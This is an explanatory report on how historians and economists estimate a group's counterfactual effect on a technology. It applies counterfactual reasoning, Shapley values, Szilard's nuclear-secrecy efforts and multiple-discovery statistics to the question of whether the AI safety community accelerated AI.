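# Estimating how much a research community changed a technology's course

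## What it means for a group to change a technology's course

Historians and economists have several ways of estimating how much a group changed a technology's course, either by bringing the technology about sooner or by giving it a different form. People now dispute this question about artificial intelligence (AI), because some of those who feared that advanced AI could end in catastrophe helped to start the companies that lead the field. Critics conclude that they hastened the danger. Salon (2024) made this charge against Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company DeepMind who fears that a race to build advanced AI could lead to human extinction. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of the danger, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reprinted in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023).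 AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that could do anything a human brain can. The usual reply is that large companies would have built the same technology anyway, somewhat later and with less care.

The AI safety community is the loose collection of researchers, writers, funders and organisations whose stated aim is to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2010 and later sold it to Google. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, in late 2015. Dario Amodei and others who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. In *Ego, fear and money*, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) traced all three companies to people who worried about AI and believed they were the right ones to build it. This report calls such companies safety-motivated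 labs, a term that refers to the reasons their founders gave and not to how the companies later behaved.

### Counterfactual impact

The counterfactual impact of a group is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes it as the value of the world with the agent minus the value of the world without. Statisticians express the same idea through potential outcomes. Let Y₁ be the outcome if the group exists and Y₀ the outcome if it does not:

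counterfactual impact = Y₁ − Y₀

When the outcome is a date, subtracting the other way round makes an earlier arrival a positive number. If a milestone arrives at date T₁ with the group and would have arrived at T₀ without the group, the acceleration is T₀ − T₁.

The group existed, so we can observe Y₁ but not Y₀, and more archival research won't change that. Medical researchers have the same problem with every patient, who either takes the drug or doesn't. They get around it by giving the drug to a random half of a large group of patients and using the average outcome among the rest to estimate what would have happened without it. That method isn't available here, because AI has only one history and nobody decided at random whether the group would exist.

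The answer also depends on what one removes. Removing OpenAI could mean that its founders never met, in which case many of the same researchers would probably have worked at Google or a university, or it could mean removing the ideas that brought them together. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, an essay that imagines such a world in detail, is much closer to the second: Yudkowsky never talks to Hassabis or Altman, prominent academics never become worried, and none of the three labs exists. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can still give different figures for "the effect of the safety community" if one removes three companies and the other removes a whole body of thought.

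### Dates, form and control

Disputes about a group's impact often go wrong because people haven't first agreed on which outcome they mean. It could be the date of an early milestone, such as the first widely used chatbot, or of a later one, such as AI that matches humans at most cognitive work. A group may bring the first date forward by years and the second by very little.

A group can also change the form of a technology. ChatGPT's manner came partly from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly, and members of the AI safety community did much of the early work on applying this method to language models. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* imagines a world in which companies think human ratings too expensive and sell blunter models that users learn to handle with care. The change in form may also have affected the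 technology's timing. Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in his history of the field, *What just happened?* (2026), that RLHF made ChatGPT agreeable enough for ordinary users, and that its launch then drew many billions of dollars into AI. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, thinks that training the model on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect. If he is right, RLHF changed the technology's form but had little effect on its timing.

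A group can also change who controls a technology. In October 2022 Altman suggested to OpenAI's board that the company release a small model for home computers "before Stability or someone else does" (Stability was a rival developer). One reason he gave, in an email that came out in a lawsuit and that Willison (2026) reproduced, was that the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. On Altman's assumptions, the release would barely change when the public got such a model, but it would affect who had the money to build the next one. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) also complains about control, arguing that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. That could be true even if the movement had not sped up AI at all.

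### An example with two progress curves

An invented example shows how the effect on dates can shrink. Suppose a group starts a field in year 0, and without the group someone else would have started it in year 3. The final milestone requires 60 points of progress. With the group, the field gains 5 points a year and reaches 60 in year 12.

Computers are cheaper by the time the late field starts. It can immediately run experiments that the early field had to put off until it could afford them, so it gains 7.5 points a year for its first four years. By year 7 it has 30 points and has used up this advantage. It then gains 5 points a year, like the early field, and reaches the final milestone in year 13.

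| Milestone | With the group | Without the group | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work begins (0 points) | Year 0 | Year 3 | 3 years |
| 15 points | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 years |
| 30 points | Year 6 | Year 7 | 1 year |
| Final milestone (60 points) | Year 12 | Year 13 | 1 year |

An observer in year 3, comparing a working field with an empty one, would credit the group with speeding up the technology by three years, but the final milestone comes only one year sooner. The group's defenders could use the same table to argue that the group gave society more time to prepare, since the interval between the start of work and the final milestone is twelve years with the group and ten without it. Someone who thinks society needs time to get used to a dangerous technology might accept reaching the final milestone a year sooner in exchange for two more years of watching the technology develop.

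The cheap computers in the example are an overhang, meaning unused resources that let a delayed technology advance faster once work on it begins. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* describes a stronger version. In it, large language models spread years late, but companies then build them on hardware from 2027 instead of 2024, and models the size of GPT-4 cost a few million dollars instead of a hundred million or more. The essay acknowledges that none of this is evidence. Its catch-up also relies on an invented event, in which the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, licenses its technology to other firms during the pandemic.

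How much of the gap closes depends on where the cheaper hardware comes from. If computers would have improved at the same pace in both worlds, and computing power were the only thing holding the field back, the gap would close completely. If hardware made no difference, the gap would stay at three years. It could even grow beyond three, because early success attracts investment in chips, and without that investment the late starters would have worse computers than the example assumes. Ngo emphasizes this last possibility, noting that AI investment made up 39% of real growth in the American economy in the first nine months of 2025. He also objects that people in the field who used the idea of an overhang would pick the input to AI progress they wanted to speed up, and assume without much argument that some other input would hold progress back later. Ngo points out that one can always imagine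 a worse world in which someone held back, so the argument is close to unfalsifiable. That is a fair criticism of using overhangs to justify pressing ahead, but it does not show that catch-up is small.

### Replaceability and overdetermination

In the example, the late starters would have done the early group's work three years later. Replaceability is how readily someone else would have done the same work if the actual person or group had not, and it comes in degrees. A clerk whose job has many equally good applicants is almost perfectly replaceable. A scientist whose nearest rival is ten years behind is also replaceable, but only after ten years, so the scientist's acceleration is ten years.

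An outcome is overdetermined when several causes were each sufficient to produce it, so removing any one would not change it. Sempere gives an example about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first held back from full release in 2019. In the example, ten people each copy the model and publish it, and the first publication does all the damage. Each person has a counterfactual impact of zero because the damage would still occur if that person had not published, even though there would be no damage if none of the ten had.

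An individual's impact can therefore be nil while the group's is large, which matters for the AI labs. Ngo expects that the team behind ChatGPT justified the launch by reasoning that someone else would do it if they did not. But in his account, that someone else was most likely another set of researchers who also described their work as making AI safe and were telling themselves the same thing. Where that is so, the argument may hold for one lab, but it holds for the whole community only if people outside it were ready to do the work. Companies were certainly interested in AI. Metz and colleagues describe an auction that began after the autumn of 2012, in which Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu bid for Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students until the price reached $44 million. It is harder to say whether those companies would have gone on to build general-purpose language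 models, and how soon.

Adding up the impacts of a group's members can also overstate the group's impact. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* describes four organisations that are all necessary to a project with a benefit of x. If any one withdrew, the whole benefit would be lost, so each has an impact of x, but the four together also have an impact of x, not 4x. Similarly, an investor, a founder and a writer may each truthfully say that DeepMind would not have existed without them, but adding their contributions together would count the same company three times.

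### Dividing the credit: the Shapley value

Because individual impacts do not add up to the total, some writers prefer the Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory. A participant's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the result when it joins those already present, averaged over every possible order in which the participants could join.

Suppose two researchers would each have made a discovery alone, and the discovery has a value of 1. Whichever researcher is counted first adds 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each has a Shapley value of ½. Each has a counterfactual impact of zero, because the other would have made the discovery anyway. Sempere applies this to Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time.

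Suppose instead that the discovery requires both of them. The first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each one's average is again ½.

| Case | Counterfactual impact of each | Shapley value of each | Impact of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either researcher is enough | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Both researchers are needed | 1 | ½ | 1 |

Counterfactual impact measures whether things would have gone differently without a given person, while the Shapley value divides credit or blame for a joint result. Under the Shapley value, each of the ten people who copied GPT-2 is assigned a tenth of the blame for the damage, so no one escapes it. But a researcher can have a Shapley value of ½ whether their absence would have changed nothing or everything, so the value alone cannot show that anyone altered the course of a technology.

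The shares also depend on how one counts the participants. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates 30% of its ten million people, and a small charity raises this to 35% by sending reminders. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant, but only about 45,000 for the same work if the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary. A Shapley value for "the AI safety community" would likewise depend on whether Google counted as one participant or many.

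### Leading the parade

John Wentworth (2024), in *Leading The Parade*, uses the title phrase for being in front without changing anything, like the baton-waver at the head of a marching band. If the baton-waver wandered down a side street, the band would hesitate for a moment and then continue along the route. Newton was leading the parade with calculus, because Leibniz was right behind him. Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory of information, probably was not, because the work he built on had been available for about twenty years, no new instrument or demand had appeared in the meantime, and nobody else had got far. Wentworth treats this as a matter of degree, and thinks the useful question is how many years later the discovery would have been made without that person.

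Wentworth's picture works better for when a technology arrives than for what form it takes. In the discussion under *Leading the parade*, one reader pointed out that when several designs could do the same job, people gain experience with whichever comes first, which makes it the better choice afterwards. If someone else had been in front, cars might have run on batteries, or petrol might have contained an additive other than lead. Another reader, who leads a parade every year at a Renaissance fair, reported that it goes where the leader takes it. A lab only months ahead of its rivals could therefore have little effect on when a technology arrived but a lasting effect on the design everybody copied.

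### Evidence that can stand in for the unseen world

Since nobody can observe Y₀, any estimate of it has to come from something else:

- Documents from the time let historians test each link in a supposed chain of causes against rival explanations, a method called process tracing.
- Multiples, discoveries that two or more people made independently, suggest how soon a replacement would have come along.
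- A long wait between the last prerequisite and the discovery suggests that nobody else was close.
- The sudden death of a scientist, ruler or founder removes one person from the scene almost as if at random.
- The expulsion or isolation of a community takes many people out of a field at once.
- Places where a movement was weak or absent give some idea of how things went without it.
- A synthetic control, a weighted average of unaffected places, imitates the affected place as it would otherwise have been.
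- The lag between a leading company and its nearest rival gives a rough idea of how long the world would have waited for the rival.

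## How historians argue about what would have happened otherwise

Historians and philosophers argued about whether individuals change history at all long before economists had statistical methods for this problem. In *On Heroes* (1841), the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle treated the history of the world as the biography of its great men. In *The Study of Sociology* (1873), the English philosopher Herbert Spencer objected that this leaves the great man himself unexplained. "Before he can remake his society, his society must make him," Spencer wrote. He argued that unless the great man is a miracle, he is a product of his ancestors, his language and the knowledge and institutions around him.

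The American psychologist William James, in *Great Men and their Environment* (1880), replied that Spencer had confused the background of an event with its cause. Suppose a boy throws a stone and kills a sparrow. If the Milky Way had been different, the boy might not have been standing there, but anyone who wants to protect sparrows should look for the boy. James thought Spencer's social conditions, like the Milky Way, were in the background of every event, so they could not explain why one thing happened and not another.

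James modelled his account on Darwin's. Darwin took differences between siblings, such as a longer neck, as given and asked which of them the environment would preserve. James proposed to treat geniuses the same way, as accidents of birth that a society adopts or rejects, and that change the society if it adopts them. He asked whether another mother in Stratford would have had to produce a copy of Shakespeare if Shakespeare had died in infancy.

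James accepted that society sets limits. Peter the Hermit, who preached the First Crusade, would have ended up in an asylum in 1880, and Watt could have done little in a tribe that did not know how to smelt iron. But James accused Spencer's followers of mistaking these necessary conditions for sufficient ones, as if breaking three eggs were enough to make an omelette. He also thought that individuals did a great deal to shape the form events took. An observer could have predicted that Italy and Germany would each unite if somebody got the process started, but not that each would unite under one dominant state instead of as a federation. That depended on Bismarck, Cavour and Napoleon III all holding power at the same time.

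James's evidence is weaker than his logic. He explained the long stagnation of Sardinia and Corsica by saying that no patriots able enough had appeared there, but his only evidence that they were missing was the stagnation itself. He was also sure that the American political reform movement would make more progress in one year with the right leader than in ten without, but gave no basis for the figure.

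The American anthropologist Alfred Kroeber later gave Spencer's side a better argument. Great figures tend to appear in clusters, as in classical Athens, and heredity changes too slowly to explain a burst of talent within a few generations. Kroeber inferred that every generation contains people with the necessary ability, and that the state of the culture determines how many of them achieve anything. James had noticed the clusters too, but he thought such clusters were rare because many geniuses had to appear together by chance. If Kroeber was right, a community that loses a genius usually has others who could take that person's place, but if James was right, it may wait a very long time for a replacement. The sociologist Robert Merton took Kroeber's side and, as an essay in the London Review of Books recounts, pointed to how often several scientists make the same discovery independently.

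### Could science have gone another way?

In the history of science, the dispute is more about results than about great men. The philosopher Ian Hacking asked in 1999 whether any successful investigation of the same subject would have to reach equivalent findings. Inevitabilists think it would, because nature is the same for everyone. Contingentists think physicists could, for example, have built an equally successful physics without quarks. Léna Soler, Emiliano Trizio and Andrew Pickering collected arguments on both sides in *Science as It Could Have Been* (2015). Inevitabilists often challenge their opponents to produce such an alternative science. Contingentists answer that the demand is unfair, since it took many thousands of people several generations to build the science we have.

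Someone who thinks the discovery of a scientific law was inevitable can still believe that individuals matter, because one person may find it fifty years early. Technology leaves more room for contingency than science does, since several designs may work, as with battery and petrol cars.

The historian Peter Bowler's *Darwin Deleted* (2013) is a book-length counterfactual that removes one person, Charles Darwin. In Bowler's scenario, as Kohn recounts it in *The Evolution of a Theory*, a seasick young Darwin falls overboard from HMS Beagle on a stormy night in 1832. Bowler leaves the rest of Victorian science and society in place, including Alfred Russel Wallace, who thought of natural selection independently, and the writers who already believed in evolution. Bowler judges that Wallace could not have filled Darwin's place, because he had less standing among scientists and had not spent twenty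 years gathering evidence.

In Bowler's world without Darwin, educated people accept by 1900 that species evolve, about when they did in reality, but they do not know that natural selection is the cause. Rival theories of how evolution works gain more scientific and cultural power than they had in reality, as Dentinger (2014) explains in *Evolving Without Darwin*. Biologists arrive at natural selection only in the twentieth century, decades later than they actually did.

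Bowler's best evidence is that, even with Darwin's influence, many biologists around 1900 accepted evolution but doubted that natural selection was its main cause. His imagined 1900 without Darwin is therefore close to the real one, which makes the story believable because he has to invent very little. It also means that, if Bowler is right, most of Darwin's distinctive effect came after 1900, the part of the story furthest from the evidence. The argument also depends heavily on how persuasive Wallace would have been. A historian who thought that Wallace would have won over the leading naturalists within ten years could accept everything else in the book and still conclude that Darwin was quite replaceable.

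Some critics think the counterfactual method itself can leave out wider context. Bowler argues that without the shock of *On the Origin of Species*, religion would have had more time to come to terms with evolution. The Times Higher Education reviewer of *Darwin Deleted* objects that this omits how one-sided the relationship is, because religion may need to make peace with evolution but evolution has no need of religion.

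### Rules for a disciplined counterfactual

The political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out standards for such arguments in 1996. Three of them are especially useful here:

- Change as little of history as possible. One wave in 1832 is a small change, while a Victorian Britain with no interest in evolution would be a very large one.
- State the principle that connects the change to its supposed result. Bowler's is roughly that a radical theory needs a well-placed advocate with a mass of evidence, and one can check this against other theories.
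- Stay consistent with known facts. A world without Darwin cannot have Wallace publishing on natural selection in 1850, because he did not think of it until 1858.

*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* does badly on the first of these rules, since it removes a whole movement and then adds ASML's unrelated licensing decision. A counterfactual also becomes less probable with each added step, even when every step seems likely. If it has five steps, each with an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole story has only a 33% chance of being right (0.8⁵).

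Researchers who use process tracing, by contrast, study the history that did happen, looking for the evidence that each link in a causal claim should have left behind. Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, named the kinds of test this involves. A claim has to pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does little to prove it. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town that day, but so were many other people. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a claim, but failing does little to disprove it. If witnesses saw the suspect holding the smoking gun, the suspect is very probably guilty, but the lack of such witnesses does not clear anyone.

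Both tests follow from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on a claim by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. With some invented probabilities:

| Test | Probability of the evidence if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Effect on the odds if the evidence turns up | Effect if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | × 1.9 | × 0.1 |
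| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | × 15 | × 0.7 |

Historians can rarely put real figures in such a table, so they have to judge how demanding a test is.

### Leo Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The physicist Leo Szilard is a good case for these methods because he tried both to restrain a technology and to hasten it. He is also popular with people who worry about AI. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj suggests that they should have tried Szilard's first plan, secrecy, before moving on to his second, urging the American government to build the atomic bomb.

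Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He patented the idea in 1934, and by 1936 the British War Office had accepted the patent and agreed to keep it secret, according to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Katja Grace studied his efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. According to MIRI's summary of her findings, *New report* (2015), it is unclear whether Szilard wanted the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, and the patent did neither.

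Szilard learned of fission in January 1939. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" to the proposal to keep fission work secret. Szilard still wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who was working on the same problem in Paris. At the end of March, Szilard's friends cabled a fuller plan, in which journals would register papers to protect the authors' priority but delay printing them. Physicists in America and Britain agreed to cooperate, but Joliot refused. On 22 April, *Nature* printed his group's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible.

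Both Weart and MIRI credit Joliot's paper with setting off government programmes in several countries. The claim passes a hoop test, because it was after the paper appeared that George Thomson warned the British government and Georg Joos, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to ministries in Berlin. It is less clear how long Germany would have waited if Joliot had not published. Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this kind of experiment at the time, which suggests that secrecy would have delayed Germany at least a little. But German chemists had discovered fission, and newspapers were already printing stories about atomic power.

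American physicists began to censor themselves in June 1940, when Gregory Breit set up a committee to screen papers on fission. Breit had become concerned through long conversations with Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner, which is nearly conclusive evidence of Szilard's influence. But France was falling to Germany that month, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such scheme six months earlier. The war might have led to censorship without Szilard, though perhaps not in time to stop the papers he had already persuaded people to hold back.

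### The graphite measurements

One of those withheld results concerned graphite. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. For ordinary uranium, the practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, eventually persuaded him to keep the result secret.

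German physicists then measured carbon for themselves, concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and chose heavy water instead, but never got enough of it. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. If so, Szilard's insistence on secrecy kept Germany from its best route to a reactor.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the measurements in the German reports. In January 1941 Walther Bothe tested the purest graphite that Siemens made in quantity. He put the absorption of carbon itself, meaning how readily its nucleus captures a neutron, at 7.5 millibarns, with an uncertainty of 1. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work if this figure was above 7.8. Bothe thought the impurities in his sample were harmless because he had burned some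 of the graphite and found that the ash absorbed little, but boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, had escaped during the burning.

Weart's story depends on the Germans continuing to believe that carbon was the problem, and they did not. Within three months Wilhelm Hanle reported that boron might account for Bothe's result, and in February 1942 the German Army's own review acknowledged the boron and said that carbon's true absorption was probably lower. The review still rejected graphite, saying that purifying it further was "practically impossible".

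Some historians object to Weart's account on the ground that German scientists knew graphite could be purified and decided against it. The documents support only part of this. The scientists did know about the boron, but when Joos and Hanle tried to drive it out of graphite by electrical heating, they failed. After the war a former Siemens factory director told Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known nuclear physicist, that the firm could have supplied purer graphite at any time. Park and colleagues suspect that he was thinking of heating at higher temperatures, which removes many metal compounds and leaves the boron behind. Their corrected figures show how far the German material was from what Fermi eventually used:

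| Material | Absorption (millibarns) | Impurities, as equivalent boron (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary American graphite (AGX) | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| American graphite from unusually pure coke (Speer) | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| The same coke, heated further (AGOT) | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | none |

The Siemens figure falls just below the limit of 7.8, but Park and colleagues cite a later calculation that a reactor made from this graphite would have had to be much larger than Fermi's, too large to be practical. The Americans also had little margin. They depended on very pure petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, from one company in Pennsylvania, and on top priority in the war economy. Even then, a test pile with the improved graphite in May 1942 produced only 0.995 new neutrons for each one used, and a chain reaction needs at least 1. Germany's imports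 of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of every kind.

Suppose that Fermi had published in 1940. His figure was 3.0 millibarns, which was nearly right, although Park and colleagues think he got it through errors in his experiment. Heisenberg had predicted the same number in 1939. Bothe would have had more reason to distrust his own result, and the Germans might have understood their boron problem some months earlier. They would still have lacked a source of clean coke. Hanle found sugars with practically no boron, but nobody could make graphite from sugar economically by the ton. A counterfactual in which Germany builds a graphite reactor therefore has to change both Fermi's decision and the regime's economic priorities in the middle of the war, which breaks the rule of smallest change.

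This evidence greatly weakens the claim about Germany, but it does not settle Weart's further suggestion that the figure could have redirected Soviet and British work. Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts overall probably slowed the German project "in expectation" (on average across the ways things might have gone), but that this may not have mattered because the project was far behind for other reasons. The newer work on graphite makes the second half of that conclusion more convincing. Szilard could not have known in 1940 how little clean coke Germany would have, so his request may have been sensible even if it changed nothing.

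### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilard is better known for trying to hasten the bomb. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein prepared a letter warning President Roosevelt that nuclear weapons might be possible. The letter cannot have provoked the German programme, because German universities were already at work when Roosevelt received it in October, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*.

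The letter did lead to an Advisory Committee on Uranium. If it also started the American bomb programme, the committee should have driven that programme forward. The claim fails this hoop test. The committee's first funds were $6,000 for materials, according to the physicist Henry Smyth in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account. Weart describes the committee as almost inactive in the months that followed.

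The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), that the push to build the bomb came from Britain. In 1941 British scientists concluded that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty, and sent a report there. The chairman of the uranium committee did not pass it on. A British visitor came to find out what had happened to it and persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. Bush then took control of the work and turned it into a programme to produce bombs. Wellerstein doubts that the date of the bomb would have changed much without the letter. He thinks another part of the government would soon have formed a similar committee, since the Naval Research Laboratory was already interested.

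The letter probably had some smaller effects. The committee had recommended buying four tons of graphite, and Anderson and Fermi used about that much in April 1940, so Szilard's appeal to the government may have helped pay for the measurement he later wanted to keep secret. Wellerstein adds that the committee may have kept some scientists working on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work.

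Szilard's two plans were awkwardly connected. Thomson began experiments in Britain after the French paper that Szilard had tried to stop, and British work prompted Bush to act. If Joliot had agreed not to publish, the American bomb might have come later as well. But Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who worked out in Britain in 1940 that a bomb was feasible, might have done so anyway.

### Why documents do not give a number of months

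Process tracing can show that a link in a causal story is weak, but not how long the delay would have been without it. Wellerstein judges that the delay without the letter would have been small, but the archives don't show how long the Navy would have taken to set up its own committee. Even people with full information at the time could not forecast the actual programme well. In late 1942 Bush expected it to cost $400 million and to start producing bombs around the end of 1944. It cost $2 billion, and the first bombs were ready in July 1945. Wellerstein thinks Bush's date was close partly by coincidence, since the project did not go as Bush had planned. A historian estimating the date in a world without Szilard has much less information than Bush had.

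Hindsight also affects which causes people look for. Because the German reactor failed, writers after the war looked for a mistake to explain it, and Heisenberg blamed air between Bothe's graphite blocks for spoiling the experiment. Park and colleagues calculate that even 1% air would have more than doubled the measured absorption, which does not fit Bothe's data. Knowing about fission also makes Szilard's patent look more prophetic than it was. Wellerstein points out that it contained many wrong ideas, that no experiment supported it, and that Szilard wanted to start his search with iridium, about fifteen elements away from uranium.

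Chance also limits these arguments. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) warns that the development of a world-changing technology is partly random and might not go the same way twice. If the 1940s were rerun without Szilard, the bomb might arrive on a different date for reasons unrelated to him.

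## Multiple discovery as evidence that people are replaceable

The documents about Szilard don't show how long someone else would have taken to do what he did. When two people make the same discovery independently, we can see who would have replaced either of them. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, so if Bell had died as a child, the telephone would probably not have come much later.

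In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. Merton later named these multiples. A discovery that only one person or team makes is a singleton. Ogburn and Thomas's paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, argued that inventions are inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, added that enough investigators must also have turned their attention to the problem. He thought the idea's own history supported it, since Macaulay, Engels, Einstein and many others had pointed it out before him.

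### Singletons as forestalled multiples

In a 1961 paper, Merton argued that multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one scientist, are the normal case. He thought singletons, discoveries made by only one, need a special explanation because most would have been multiples if one scientist had not published first. The others working on the problem read the paper and drop their own work, so historians record a single discoverer. The historian John Hedley Brooke recounts that Merton cited scientists' concern for priority as evidence, since someone who believed that nobody else could make the discovery would have no reason to hurry.

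Merton also used the case of the English scientist Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished when he died in 1810. Other people rediscovered them without access to his work, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*. Cavendish was replaceable, but the dates suggest that replacement can take years or decades. He showed in the early 1770s that electric force falls off with the square of the distance, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published that law in 1785, about 12 years later. In 1781 Cavendish found that the current through a conductor is proportional to the voltage, which Georg Ohm published in 1827, 46 years later.

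Merton still wanted to keep a place for genius. He and Elinor Barber went through some 400 papers and addresses by the physicist Lord Kelvin and found at least 32 discoveries that other scientists, 30 in total, had also made independently. On this view, a genius is someone whose discoveries it would take many other scientists to make. Merton called such a person "merely an efficient source of insight", as quoted on Edge, a website of essays about science. Removing Kelvin would then have delayed dozens of discoveries, though perhaps most of them only slightly.

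A discovery made only once could never count against Merton's claim, since he could always say that somebody else would have made it later. Merton himself called the claim an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis", a phrase that *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) repeats. Testing it requires knowing how common multiple discoveries are.

Ogburn and Thomas's list cannot show how common multiple discovery is. They searched for multiples and recorded the ones they found, but did not count discoveries that had a single finder. Their 148 cases would be about 15% of 1,000 discoveries but only about 0.15% of 100,000. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, makes the same criticism of all such lists, which show that several people can have the same idea but not how often this happens.

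### A model in which discovery is luck

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that luck alone could produce a list of multiple discoveries. In his example, 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Some apples will have several people reaching for them and others will have none, even though every apple is equally easy to reach.

Let m be the average number of finders per possible discovery. If finders come upon discoveries independently and at random, the number of finders follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k finders is

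P(k) = mᵏ · e^(−m) / k!

Here e is about 2.718. Nobody makes a given discovery with probability e^(−m), and exactly one person makes it with probability m·e^(−m). Among the discoveries that somebody does make, the share that are multiples is therefore

1 − m·e^(−m) / (1 − e^(−m))

In Price's example, m is 1. Out of 1,000 ideas, people miss 368, find 368 once and find 264 more than once, so multiples make up 42% of the 632 ideas found. If m is 0.05, people miss 951 of the 1,000 ideas, and about 2.5% of those they find are multiples. The table compares both cases with Merton's 1961 collection, which by coincidence also contained 264 multiples.

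| Number of finders | Model, m = 1 | Merton's collection | Model, m = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | not counted | 951 |
| One | 368 | not counted | 48 |
| Two | 184 | 179 | 1.2 |
| Three | 61 | 51 | 0.02 |
| Four or more | 19 | 34 | under 0.001 |

The chance that someone else made the same discovery as a given finder is higher than the proportion of discoveries that are multiples, because a discovery with three finders counts once among the discoveries but three times among the finders. In Price's example, 632 of the 1,000 finders share their discovery with someone else, so a finder chosen at random has a 63% chance of having a replacement. When m is 0.05, the chance is about 5%.

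The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested Price's model on Merton's collection and on Ogburn and Thomas's list. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a set of summaries of his own papers, he reports that the Poisson distribution predicted almost all the variation in how many multiples had two finders, three finders and so on. But the fitted model also implies that scientists miss more than a third of possible discoveries. Simonton concluded that a great deal of scientific progress is not inevitable, and that luck matters too much for either the great-genius theory or social determinism to be right. He later analysed 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, and again found the most support for chance.

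The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected that this model leaves out communication. After one scientist announces a discovery, others should be less likely to make it independently. They proposed a "contagious" Poisson distribution, in which one scientist's discovery changes the chance that another will make it. Simonton replied that the contagion in the data was close to zero, and that one scientist's discovery made another's slightly more likely, not less.

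Both sides fitted curves to lists that left out every idea found only once and every idea nobody found, so they could estimate m, the mean number of discoveries per idea, only from the proportions among the multiples. A Poisson distribution has m/3 triples for every double, so Merton's 51 triples and 179 doubles suggest an m of about 0.85. That figure is too high if historians are more likely to notice a discovery with three claimants than one with two, and Simonton suspected that many multiples with few finders had gone uncounted. The conclusion that scientists miss about a third of ideas comes from the same figure, and a lower m would mean they miss far more.

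The simple model also predicts too few cases with many finders, as the last row of the table shows. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same long tail in four collections: Merton's, a larger one of Simonton's, one of protein structures and one they assembled from citation data. A tail like this would appear if ideas differed greatly in m, with a few attracting many researchers and most attracting hardly any. Li and colleagues reject the Poisson model but still agree with Merton that breakthroughs are inevitable. That doesn't follow from the tail, because we can't tell from the proportions among multiples how many breakthroughs had one finder or none.

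### Counting multiples in a whole population

A better estimate starts from a complete population of projects or discoveries and counts the multiples in it. Clancy collected several attempts.

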